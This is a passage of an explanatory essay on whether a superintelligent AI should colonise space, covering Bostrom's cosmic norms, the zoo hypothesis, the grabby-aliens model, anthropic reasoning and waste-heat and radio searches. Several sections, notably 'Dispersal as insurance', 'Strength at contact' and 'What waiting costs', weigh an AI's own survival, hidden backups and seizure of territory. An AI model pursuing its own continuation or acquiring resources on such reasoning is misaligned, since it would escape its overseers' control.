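Bostrom thinks that the host would plausibly care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. An AI's cooperativeness depends partly on its decision theory and partly on whether its goals are resource-satiable, meaning that modest resources almost fully meet them. He considers human values quite satiable, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI with resource-hungry goals, which keep gaining value from additional matter and energy,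 would be harder to cooperate with. Giving an AI a highly satiable goal might also be technically easier than aligning it fully with what people want. But if most of the host's members are AIs that were misaligned in the same way, they might welcome another AI with the same goal, even a resource-hungry one.

### The "Hail Mary" proposal

Bostrom's idea of an AI that defers to unseen agents dates back to at least *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), which sought a fallback in case people could not work out how to give an AI good values. The AI would instead try to be guided by other AIs that might exist elsewhere. In one version, the AI imagines that a message appears before an alien superintelligence and asks what program the alien would like the AI to run. The AI predicts the answer and runs that program. The hope is that some alien AIs have values reasonably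 close to ours.

Another version relies on trade. The designers make the AI want alien AIs to build a "cookie", some object that costs them almost nothing, such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI cannot build cookies in their regions itself, so it has a reason to do what they want in return. Leaving out a very small extra term, Bostrom's formula for the AI's utility is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

where U₁ measures success at its main goal, U₂ is the share of alien AIs that have built a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. Take an AI that wants only paperclips, controls 100 billion galaxies and has γ set at 0.1. If 1 per cent of alien AIs built cookies, its utility would rise by a factor of 1.001. It should therefore be willing to give up about 0.1 per cent of its galaxies, or 100 million, to bring this about. (Bostrom puts the figure at a billion, ten times what the formula gives.)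 If even a few of the aliens cared about humans, they could spend part of this influence on us.

The result depends on how the designers define U₂. If U₂ were the share of all regions of space that contain a cookie, and civilizations were extremely rare, the aliens could not noticeably change it, so the AI would ignore them and make paperclips.

### Whether the norms would forbid expansion

Bostrom does not list the cosmic norms, and he never suggests that they ban expansion. Several of his remarks count against such a ban. He argues that the host may want us to build superintelligence, because human civilization is almost powerless outside the thin crust of one planet and knows little about what the norms require. A superintelligent AI could work out more of them and act on them throughout its region. It might also be a valuable trading partner and help to maintain order, but it could do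 much less of all this if it never left its planet.

Some of Bostrom's other remarks support restraint. He suggests that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong in an agent that hopes to join the host, and a race to seize every reachable star seems a good example of that mindset. He also tentatively thinks that delays in harvesting resources matter comparatively little to the host, so an AI might be able to start slowly without offending it.

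How much an AI could gain by expanding might depend on how the host shares out influence. Bostrom mentions schemes such as one vote per civilization, one vote per joule of free energy, and extra votes for civilizations that arose earlier. An AI would gain influence with every star it settled if votes went by energy, but none if each civilization had one vote. Bostrom advises against picking whichever scheme we find most appealing and insisting on it.

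### The zoo hypothesis

John Ball's 1973 zoo hypothesis involves a more definite rule, to leave Earth alone. The motive might be to preserve Earth or to spare us the harm that contact could do.

The main evidence for such a rule is that nobody has taken over our planet. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) considers the optimistic assumption that one technological species arose in the Galaxy every year and lasted 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist today, and we could easily have missed them. But about 10 billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, and none of them took over Earth. Crawford thinks that technological species must either have held back deliberately or never have been common. He finds the second explanation more likely because he sees no reason why many independent species would all keep the same rule.

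In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) simulated how far one set of rules could spread. The model places civilizations in a ring between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy and gives each an arrival date and a lifespan. A newcomer joins an older civilization's group if the older one's signals reach its planet before it develops technology, because it then grows up knowing the existing rules. When civilizations lasted about 100,000 years and their arrival dates typically varied by 100 million years, each one formed its own group until there were more than 300 civilizations. A single "Galactic Club" was likely only if civilizations generally lasted much longer and arose close together in time, and one very old civilization was not enough to unite the rest.

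Advanced AIs might last for many millions of years, which would meet the first condition but not the second. Separate groups could also agree on a rule after they met, but Forgan expects them to start with very different views. He concludes that a galaxy-wide zoo rule would most likely have been imposed on some of them by political or military means, which would be domination. An AI that takes the silence as evidence of a zoo rule should therefore also expect somebody to be enforcing it. Forgan's earlier paper, *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), adds that a single group in favor of interference would seriously weaken the hypothesis.

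Even if the zoo rule existed, it would not keep an AI from Earth at home. The rule protects planets with life, so the AI could obey it and still settle lifeless ones.

An AI could look for evidence of past civilizations without leaving the solar system. Crawford discusses a proposal to search the soil of the Moon and planets for microscopic artificial particles. Any spacefaring species would produce a lot of debris, and starlight would push the smallest pieces into interstellar space. Civilizations that were hiding from us might have no way to keep these particles out of the solar system. Finding some would show that other civilizations had existed, but not what rules they followed.

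### Hanson's rule-enforcing visitors

Robin Hanson arrived at a rule that would apply directly to expansion when he looked for the most believable way that some unidentified flying objects could be alien visitors. In *UFOs*, he supposes that life begins only about once per million galaxies, but that rocks carried it from one planet to the cluster of newborn stars that included the Sun. It then evolved separately around many of those stars, and one planet produced a civilization millions of years ahead of ours. That civilization has had time to remake the Galaxy but has visibly not done so. Hanson infers that it has a rule against mass expansion and other large visible changes, which a strong central government probably enforces. The motive might be environmentalism, or the government might want to protect its control, which distant colonies would threaten.

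Humans seem likely to break such a rule eventually, which would give the visitors a reason to come. In *explaining all the weird ufo aliens*, Hanson points out that destroying us would have been the simplest solution. He concludes that they would rather we comply voluntarily, and that they let us glimpse their abilities so that we look up to them and copy them. They probably also have a "stick plan" in case persuasion fails.

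If the story were true, an AI would gain nothing by staying quiet, because the enforcers would already be here. They would still want it not to expand. They might object even to Ivliev's small, dormant probes, since a government worried about losing control would not want colonies it could not see.

Hanson calls the story "not crazy" but does not claim that it is true. In the 2026 post *aliens are not crazy unlikely*, he puts the probability that some of the objects are aliens at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 before counting any sightings, and argues that the best sightings are strong enough evidence to overcome those odds. Crawford disagrees, seeing no persuasive evidence that the sightings involve alien technology and no logical reason to connect the two. Even real visitors might not be enforcing anything, and one reader of Hanson's blog suggested that they could be old exploration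 probes with no instructions for dealing with us.

Hanson's starting odds of 1 in 1,000 that the visitors exist would not deter many AIs by themselves. Even if the visitors would certainly destroy any AI that expanded, those odds would deter an AI only if it expected to gain less than about 0.1 per cent by expanding.

### The ladder of assumptions

Bostrom's argument does not depend on any story as specific as Hanson's. It does need several general assumptions, and each of them relies on the ones before it:

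1. Advanced agents are rational enough for others to predict how they will decide.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a very large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
4. Some of these preferences give outsiders a moral or prudential reason to comply.
5. A superintelligent AI could find out what the preferences are.

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent.

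The first step is open to doubt because intelligent aliens might not reason as we do. Octopuses are clever and good at manipulating objects, but nothing about their success suggests that they do. Aliens might be very well adapted to their own world and still be poor partners for ECL, which only works between agents that decide in similar ways. The third step fails if advanced civilizations lose interest in distant regions or think it wrong to interfere in them. For the fifth step, an AI might be able to deduce what rational agents would agree on, but it probably could not establish by thought alone that any exist nearby. Today's language models also give different answers about how much weight a cosmic host should get.

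### Acting on unknown norms

It is hard to see how norms could guide an AI that does not know them. For every stronger agent that would punish expansion, one can imagine another that would punish leaving stars unused. If the two punishments are equally likely and equally severe, they cancel out, and the AI might as well do what it already wanted.

The best reply is that many other possibilities do not cancel out, because hosts with very different values would mostly prefer a newcomer that cooperates and stops when asked over one that picks fights. A visitor to a foreign country who doesn't know the local customs can still guess that people will object to theft but not to being asked first. Similarly, agents with different goals could have reasons to favor accurate beliefs, concern for others' interests, the avoidance of extreme suffering and a willingness to compromise.

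An AI that is unsure of the host's norms also has reason to investigate before taking irreversible steps. If it holds back, it can usually expand later, but if it dismantles an inhabited planet, it cannot restore what lived there. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the host strongly wants the AI to expand and a 10 per cent chance that it strongly objects, and that pleasing the host is worth 100 and offending it is worth −100. If the AI expands at once, the expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 0. If it first finds out what the host wants, and expands only if the host does not object, the expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10, minus whatever the AI loses by waiting.

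Waiting helps only if the AI can learn something by it. A host in another universe will never contact the AI, so the AI would have to rely on reasoning, and it might be no closer to an answer after a million years than after one. Bostrom also warns that the norms might apply to what a newcomer does now, in which case waiting could itself violate them.

The reply also bears more on how an AI should expand than on whether it should. Probes that avoided living worlds, took only part of what they found and could be shut down on request would satisfy nearly everything on the list. An AI that waited until it knew more would be relying on nobody else taking the stars in the meantime.

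## The case for expanding before others arrive

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed estimate of how soon another civilization might take the stars. The grabby civilizations in its model all spread in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. No new one can start in space that another already holds. A civilization counts as quiet if it doesn't expand fast, doesn't last long or makes no visible changes.

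Hanson and colleagues built the model to explain why humans have appeared so early in the universe's history. They do not recommend expansion, and they acknowledge that it might be better if our descendants never became grabby. An argument that an AI should expand can use their numbers, but it also needs premises about what the AI would gain.

### Hard steps and the power law

The model starts from an idea Brandon Carter published in 1983. Getting from lifeless matter to a technological species may take several steps, perhaps including the origin of life and of complex cells. Carter supposed that some of these steps are "hard", meaning they would take much longer on average than a planet stays habitable.

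Take a step that needs 100 billion years on average, on a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion. The chance that it happens in time is about 5/100, or 5 per cent, and a planet that lasted twice as long would have about twice the chance. If two such steps have to happen in order, the chance is about ½ × 0.05², or 1 in 800, and doubling the time makes it four times as large. For n hard steps with average times a₁ to aₙ, the chance of finishing within a time T is roughly

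P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Making a step harder lowers every planet's chance of producing a technological species, but how that chance grows with time depends only on the number of hard steps. With six, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Cancer researchers have used the same model since the 1950s. A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, each very unlikely within a lifetime, yet about 40 per cent of people develop cancer because the body has some 30 trillion cells in which it could start.

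Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. On a planet that completes all its hard steps, the gaps between them are equal on average, even if some steps are much harder than others, and the time left at the end is about as long as one gap. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, with about 1.1 billion left, which suggests four hard steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

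### Why humans look early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but the average star will last more than five trillion years, according to Grabby Aliens, the model's website. If life must pass six hard steps to produce a technological species, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as Earth would be a million times as likely to produce one. If planets around small, long-lived stars can support life, nearly all technological species should appear there, in the very distant future.

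Hanson and colleagues combined the power law with estimates of how fast stars form and how long their planets last. If some planets stay habitable for trillions of years, humanity is among the earliest 1 per cent of technological species. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humanity is among roughly the earliest 11 per cent, assuming six hard steps.

The proposed explanation is that species have a deadline for arising. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, they will prevent later species from arising, so any species that sees an empty sky must do so before the space runs out. Our date is ordinary among those species, but it would be surprising if the universe stayed empty. This does not mean that future aliens cause us to be early.

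A simpler explanation is that planets around small stars are poorly suited to life. They may keep one side permanently facing the star and suffer from its flares. Defenders of the model reply that these problems rule out life only if it has to develop much as it did on Earth, and that planets covered by ocean would avoid most of them.

### Fitting the model to the sky

The model has only three parameters, and each comes from a different observation.

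| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a grabby civilization rises with time (n) | The timing of events in Earth's history | About 6 |
| How soon such civilizations appear | Humanity's own date | About one origin per million galaxies |
| How fast they expand | The absence of alien territory in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

The paper assumes that humans have some chance of founding a grabby civilization within about 10 million years, and that nothing about our place and time is unusual for such an origin. Humanity's date is then evidence about when grabby civilizations arise, even if we never found one. The paper compares this to standing on a strange planet and judging, from how things bounce, that you could jump 1.3 metres there. You learn something about the planet's gravity even if you never jump.

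The speed estimate depends on a selection effect. Suppose a civilization starts expanding a billion light years away. If its frontier moves at 90 per cent of light speed, its light reaches us after a billion years and the frontier follows about 110 million years later. Only someone living here during that short interval could see it coming. At 10 per cent of light speed, the interval would be 9 billion years. (Both figures ignore the expansion of the universe.)

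S. Jay Olson expresses the same effect as a fraction in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). If a civilization expands at v, a fraction of light speed, then 1 − v³ of the starting places from which its light could have reached us by now are too far away for the civilization itself to have arrived. That is 99.9 per cent at a tenth of light speed and 27 per cent at nine tenths. Slow expanders would therefore be visible all over our sky. Since we see none, any expanders are probably fast, unless their territory looks much like empty space, as Ivliev thinks it might.

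### How soon, and how many

Hanson and colleagues scattered up to 100 million possible origins at random through a simulated block of space and time, then deleted every origin that fell inside the territory of an earlier one. From this simulation, they estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they should meet another grabby civilization in 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) rounds this to a billion years.

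With six hard steps and expansion at half light speed, half of the simulated meetings came between 0.49 and 2.2 billion years after the expansion began, and 1 per cent came within 19 million years. An AI that stayed home would have at least twice as long before another civilization reached it, because only the other civilization would be closing the distance.

The model also limits how many quiet neighbors an AI should expect, because if quiet civilizations were common and often turned grabby, grabby ones would have filled the universe long ago. Suppose that quiet civilizations last a million years each and that one in R of them becomes grabby. With six hard steps, R must be over 1,000 for us to expect even one other quiet civilization to be active anywhere we could now see. To expect that one has ever existed in our galaxy, R must be over 10,000, and to expect one active here today, it must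 be over 10 million.

In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a reply to a critical video by the astronomer David Kipping, Hanson argues that anyone who thinks the Milky Way has never had another civilization should treat 10,000 as an upper limit on R. Our own chance of expanding could therefore be high, though some readers mistook 10,000 to one for a forecast of humanity's odds.

If the model is right, the dark-forest argument is about the wrong threat. A hidden, hostile civilization within a few thousand light years is unlikely. The likely threat is an expanding civilization that takes every star it reaches and whose frontier is still hundreds of millions of years away. Staying silent would not protect an AI from it. The AI would have to leave, reach an agreement or be strong enough to defend its territory.

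### Unclaimed space goes to rivals

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, shows how much an AI might lose by not expanding. In one scenario, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise in each volume the size of the observable universe. One from Earth would get about 0.1 per cent of our future light cone, the region that light leaving Earth now could ever reach, which is still more than 100,000 galaxies. In another, only about 150 arise, and one from Earth would get 31 per cent of that region, about half of what it could have taken without rivals. If nobody from Earth expands in a crowded universe, others take most of that space, whereas an AI with no rivals can wait and still collect most of the galaxies later.

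Losing space to a rival is bad for an AI only if it wanted the space or fears what the rival will do with it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) concentrates on the fear. Even if every civilization would be happy to leave the universe empty, each would have to worry that another might take galaxies and use the resources against it. Each would also know that the others had the same worry, and that a defensive land grab looks like aggression from outside. The paper concludes that the way for a civilization to minimize the risk is to take the universe first and leave unobtrusive police probes there, even if it has no other use for the space.

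This argument is close to Liu's chain of suspicion, but here mutual fear leads to expansion. The conclusion is too strong because it leaves out the chance that an existing civilization retaliates against an expander. It also depends on expansion taking very little of a civilization's resources, which is the subject of most of the paper. Armstrong and Sandberg describe dismantling Mercury in about 31 years to build solar collectors around the Sun. With 30-gram self-copying machines as payload, about six hours of the Sun's output would then launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. With 500-ton machines, the same launch would take up to 11,400 years. They admit that their figures for rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust are the weakest part of the design. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have difficulty getting beyond our own group of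 galaxies.

### Splinter groups

If launches need so little, an AI that wants to stay home must also keep everyone else home. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that any civilization could be unanimous about this. Some groups would want to spread their values or explore, and criminals or oppressed groups would want to escape. A group that fled fast enough could head for galaxies that the expansion of the universe will soon carry out of reach, and pursuers who noticed too late could never catch it. To prevent this, a dominant group would have to get there first by placing police probes across most of the universe.

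The argument applies less directly to a single AI than to a human civilization. An AI in firm control of one star system might have no factions, and it could watch every possible launch site. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that escape becomes easier once a civilization occupies several systems. An AI's distant copies could become the splinter groups, since supervising them from home would involve years of delay. An AI that worries mainly about splinter groups therefore has some reason not to create colonies, though it would still have to be sure that nothing had left before it took control.

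### Strength at contact

An AI that has expanded should be in a better position when it meets a rival. Hanson and colleagues do not model what happens at a border, where civilizations might fight or keep the peace, but their estimates show how unequal a meeting could be. They count about 100 million stars in the average galaxy, so even a grabby civilization at the low end of their range, with 100,000 galaxies, would end up with ten trillion stars. An AI that had stayed at one star would have almost nothing to bargain with if it met such a civilization.

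However, comparing total size overstates the difference in strength, because reinforcements from the middle of a territory 500 million light years in radius would need at least 500 million years to reach its edge. The first arrivals at the AI's star might be a few small probes, and an AI that had been preparing for a billion years could perhaps defeat them. But the attacker could then build more forces at nearby stars, which the AI had left unclaimed. A modest buffer of fortified star systems might therefore add more to the AI's safety than a million distant galaxies.

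The model also does not specify how an expanding civilization would treat an established neighbor. It assumes that grabby civilizations prevent new grabby ones from arising in their territory, but this does not imply that they would destroy an old, peaceful AI at a single star. An AI with few needs might find it acceptable to live as an enclave within that territory.

### Dispersal as insurance

A larger territory is also harder to destroy. Suppose an AI has ten sites, each with an even chance of destruction in some future war. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten is

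(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about once in a thousand cases. With twenty sites it would be about once in a million.

The calculation holds only if the sites' losses are independent. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of an attack that destroys every site. The chance of total loss rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,024, or about 5.1 per cent, more than fifty times the earlier figure. Adding ninety more sites would lower it only to 5 per cent. After the first few sites, the AI gains far more by removing whatever lets one attack destroy them all than by adding more sites.

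Armstrong and Sandberg mention exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts as dangers to civilizations that occupy only a few systems. Natural disasters like these are unlikely to strike many widely separated systems at once, but an intelligent enemy chooses its targets. If it captured one site, it might learn where the others were, and if all the sites ran the same software, a single flaw could be fatal to them all. Distance still offers some protection, since news of an attack travels at light speed, faster than any fleet.

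The obvious remedy is to make the sites different from one another and keep each unaware of where the others are. But sites that differ in design may also differ in goals, and the AI could found its own rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg expect little drift if probes fly straight to their final destinations, since the most distant colony would then be only about two generations from home. Such limited drift would keep the colonies loyal but would also tend to leave them with the same weaknesses.

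Dispersal gives an AI much less reason to expand than the other arguments do. It justifies a few dozen scattered backups, perhaps as small and quiet as Ivliev's probes, but each site after that adds almost no protection. Fear of rivals gives an AI reason to keep expanding, because there is always another galaxy that someone else might use.

### What waiting costs

Even an AI that means to take everything it can reach may not need to start soon. If it spreads in all directions at a steady speed, its volume grows as the cube of the time it has been expanding. Suppose it would meet its neighbors after T years, and it waits d years before starting. The share of the volume it loses is

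1 − (1 − d/T)³

With contact after a billion years, the losses are:

| Wait before starting | Volume lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 per cent (three millionths) |
| 1 million years | 0.3 per cent |
| 10 million years | 3 per cent |
| 100 million years | 27 per cent |

The table probably overstates the loss, because it holds the date of contact fixed. If the neighbors expand at the same speed as the AI, a late start also postpones the meeting, and the frontier falls short by only half as much. The loss from a wait of 100 million years is then about 14 per cent. Cook calculates that a civilization expanding at half light speed, with nobody blocking it, loses 0.0000019 per cent of the volume if it delays by 100 years. He adds that it might lose nothing useful, since stars come in clumps with mostly empty space between them.

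An AI that delays expansion could also use the time to improve its probes. The volume they can reach grows as the cube of their speed, so a frontier that moves 1 per cent faster makes up for a wait of nearly 10 million years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, probes at half light speed could eventually reach 116 million galaxies, while probes at 80 per cent could reach 762 million and probes at 99 per cent about 4.1 billion. A thousand years of engineering before the first launch therefore looks worthwhile, as does a million years spent working out whether Bostrom's cosmic norms exist, if study could settle the question.

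A nearby rival could make waiting much more harmful. Under the formula, the loss depends only on the ratio of the wait to the time before contact, so if another AI were going to arrive in 1,000 years, an AI that waited 100 years would lose 27 per cent of the space it could otherwise have reached. The grabby-aliens model makes an alien rival that close unlikely, but a rival could come from the AI's own planet.

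Waiting also exposes the AI to disaster at home. An AI destroyed before it expands loses everything, so even a very small annual risk outweighs the volume lost by waiting. If that risk is one in a million, a wait of 1,000 years carries a 0.1 per cent chance of total loss, an expected loss more than 300 times the one in the table. The two losses are equal only when the annual risk is about three in a billion. The AI could avoid most of this danger by sending out a few backups early and delaying the large expansion, provided the backups did not attract an attacker.

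### Doubts about the deadline

The case for expanding early assumes that rivals are coming. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) challenges the first premise of the grabby-aliens model. The researchers propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. In their account, Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and perhaps for some of their necessary ancestors, and each stage of evolution became possible when the environment changed to allow it. Humans therefore arrived roughly when Earth became suitable for them. Without hard steps there is no power law, and humanity's date no longer looks so early.

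This would not necessarily leave an AI with fewer neighbors. If intelligence is likely to arise on a suitable planet, there should be many civilizations. Kipping took a similar view in his video and suggested that aggressive expansion doesn't happen, for some unknown reason. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replies that each civilization would then need an extremely small chance of expanding, although rough engineering studies suggest that expansion is possible and competition would favor it. He finds it easier to believe that life almost never gets as far as we have. He also rejects Kipping's complaint that the claim about speed is untestable, since we will learn how fast probes can go by designing and flying them.

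Two years after that exchange, Kipping published his own model of how self-copying machines could fill the universe (*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, 2026). It has no hard steps. Its three parameters are the rate at which galaxies produce such an "infection", the speed at which it spreads and the earliest date one could start. If infections could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full today even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. This result makes the hard-steps dispute somewhat less important, because very rare expanders could fill the universe on either view, but it doesn't show whether any exist.

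### What our own existence is evidence for

The next step in the argument depends on what we can infer from our own existence, which philosophers disagree about. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) explains the two main principles using an imaginary reasoner called Alice. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Alice should reason as if she were randomly selected from some larger population of observers. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she should favor hypotheses that make her own existence more likely, which usually means hypotheses with more observers like her.

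Kipping shows how SIA could support the existence of expanders. Let λ be the rate at which they appear, and suppose that species like ours arise in proportion to it. The fraction of the universe still unfilled is e^(−kλ), where k depends on the speed and the time available. The number of species like ours is then proportional to

λ × e^(−kλ)

The number of species is greatest when kλ = 1, because a lower λ produces fewer of them and a higher λ leaves them less room to live. The universe is then 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, full. An AI that accepted SIA should therefore expect expanders to exist and to have already filled much of the universe. Under SSA, our existence in an unfilled region is very little evidence of how full the universe is, because a nearly full universe and a nearly empty one would both contain some observers like us. Kipping presents the calculation as a rough guide,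 since it ignores how stars and civilizations change over time.

Cook found a sharper split between SIA and SSA. Under SIA, he is almost certain that there will be many grabby civilizations in the part of the universe our descendants could reach. Under SSA, with a population limited to civilizations at about our stage, he is about 85 per cent confident that there will be none. Hanson and colleagues implicitly used that version of SSA, so this result contradicts their conclusion. But it depends heavily on whether planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life. Someone who is certain that these planets can support it should expect grabby civilizations under SSA as well.

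Hanson's reply, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, focuses on Cook's starting assumptions, which favored few hard steps and short-lived planets. Cook assumed a typical maximum habitable period of about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the actual median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion. Under Cook's assumptions humans hardly look early, so there is little need for a deadline to explain our date. Cook also tried a much wider range of lifetimes, but 60 per cent of the resulting worlds had less than one grabby civilization per observable universe, too few to create a deadline. Hanson accepts that few hard steps or short-lived planets would also explain our date, and claims only that Cook has not ruled out the deadline.

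Barta (2023) raises a different objection in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*. If grabby civilizations fill the universe, almost all observers should belong to one, so it is surprising that we do not. The deadline explains why we do not live late, around a small star, but it creates this very similar puzzle.

One possible reply is that the right population contains only species that evolved on their own planet. Barta objects that this choice is arbitrary. If we may exclude grabby aliens because we know we are not among them, we may exclude the inhabitants of small stars for the same reason, and then there is nothing left for the deadline to explain. Another possible reply is that whatever fills the universe has few or no experiences. Barta considers fleets of automated probes with no one aboard, but thinks it strange that a civilization would take so much space and leave it unpopulated.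 That seems less strange if the expander is an AI with no interest in creating observers.

An AI could put off choosing between these principles. If rivals are certain, it would lose up to 27 per cent of its eventual volume by waiting 100 million years. If it has no rivals, it would lose about 2 per cent, scaling up from Cook's figure for a 100-year delay, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. An AI that put the chance of rivals at 15 per cent would expect to lose about 6 per cent. If it waited only 1,000 years, it would lose at most three millionths of its eventual volume, whichever principle is right.

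## What can be detected across space

An AI that delayed expanding could use the time to look for other civilizations. The same physical limits would apply to what it could detect and what they could detect of it. If large-scale industry cannot be hidden, an AI that saw no sign of it could conclude that nobody nearby has any, but it could not hide its own. If such industry can be hidden, the AI could conceal its own, but seeing none elsewhere would be little evidence about who else is there.

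### Searches for waste heat

Astronomers look for technosignatures (observable signs of technology). Waste heat is one of the most general, because a civilization would emit it whether or not it wanted to communicate. A civilization that surrounded a star with solar collectors would dim the star's visible light and give off the captured energy as infrared radiation.

Project Hephaistos searched for this pattern among about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. In 2024 it reported seven candidates, all small red stars with more infrared than expected. The James Webb Space Telescope later observed two of them, and Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that in both cases the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star. Blain (2024), in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?*, had already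 estimated that dusty galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports radio sources slightly to one side of three of the other five stars, which also suggests background galaxies. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) describes a new case, in which the star's extra infrared could come from warm dust or from another hidden galaxy.

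A civilization that had spread through a whole galaxy would be visible from much farther away. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, examined 129 nearby galaxies and found no waste heat beyond what stars, dust and black holes could explain. To learn what they might have missed, they added simulated waste heat to the measurements and tried to detect it. In old galaxies with little dust, they detected it half the time when the simulated civilization used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. In dusty spiral galaxies like ours, the civilization had to use about 20 per cent to be detected as often.

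*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) used a much larger sample of 19,617 galaxies and concluded that at most about one in 6,000 could be turning 21 per cent or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at around 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm day. Curtis and colleagues object that this study left out galaxies with unusual infrared colors, which might include any that a civilization had altered. Huang and colleagues got nearly the same limit when they included those galaxies.

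### Searches for radio signals

Radio surveys have covered many stars, but mostly for transmitters far stronger than ours. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked for radio emission from stars within about 330 light years, using images taken between 2017 and 2026. Fifty-one of the stars lined up with a radio source, but fifty were known natural emitters and the last source was not at the star.

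A transmitter broadcasting equally in all directions from a typical star in the survey could have gone unnoticed at any power below about 8 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 40,000 times humanity's entire power supply. Croft calculates that Earth's radio leakage would have been detectable only out to 16,300 times the Earth-Sun distance, or about a quarter of a light year, so the survey would have missed an exact copy of Earth around any of its stars. It could rule out the leakage expected from a civilization using 1,000 times as much power as we do only for Barnard's star, six light years away.

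In *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025) reanalysed an older survey that looked for radio signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies. The survey had targeted about 1,300 stars, but they used a model of the Galaxy to estimate that it had covered about 6.2 million, including stars in the background. They concluded that, within about 8,000 light years, fewer than one star system in 100,000 has a nearly constant transmitter that would look to us at least 2,500 times as powerful as the Arecibo radar. If the same limit held throughout a galaxy of 300 billion stars, there could still be up to three million of these transmitters.

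### How much the silence counts

Suppose that before looking at the sky, an AI gives a 40 per cent probability to having no neighbors, 40 per cent to nearby expanders that capture much of the starlight around them, and 20 per cent to neighbors that all hide. If it then sees an empty sky, it can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each probability by the chance of an empty sky if that possibility is true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent.

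| Possibility | Before looking | Chance of an empty sky | Product | After looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody there | 40% | 100% | 0.400 | 66.2% |
| Visible expanders | 40% | 2% | 0.008 | 1.3% |
| Everybody hiding | 20% | 98% | 0.196 | 32.5% |

Detecting nothing nearly rules out civilizations that expand visibly, but it barely changes the odds between an empty galaxy and one where every civilization is hiding. The empty galaxy was twice as likely before the AI looked and is 2.04 times as likely afterwards. Hidden neighbors have become more probable only because the search nearly ruled out visible expanders. An AI that began by thinking hidden neighbors ten times as likely as an empty galaxy would still hold roughly that view after the most thorough search.

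The searches also say very little about neighbors that are not hiding but use no more power than we do.

The more civilizations there are, the less likely it is that all of them stay hidden. If each decides independently and has a 99 per cent chance of hiding, the chance that all stay hidden is about 90 per cent for ten civilizations and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue similarly in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that if only 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves, the silence would be almost as puzzling as before.

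A large hidden population therefore needs a common cause. In the dark-forest argument, every civilization has the same reason to hide, and hunters remove those that do not. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that such a cause exists. The chance that a thousand civilizations would all be invisible is then at least 30 per cent, so the empty sky lowers the odds that they exist by a factor of only about three.

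### Why an empty galaxy might be unsurprising

Silence is about as likely if neighbors are hiding as if there are none, so the AI's conclusion depends mostly on how likely it thought neighbors were to begin with. People often estimate this with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets where life begins and the time for which a civilization stays detectable. Sandberg and colleagues argue that using a single best guess for each factor produces false confidence.

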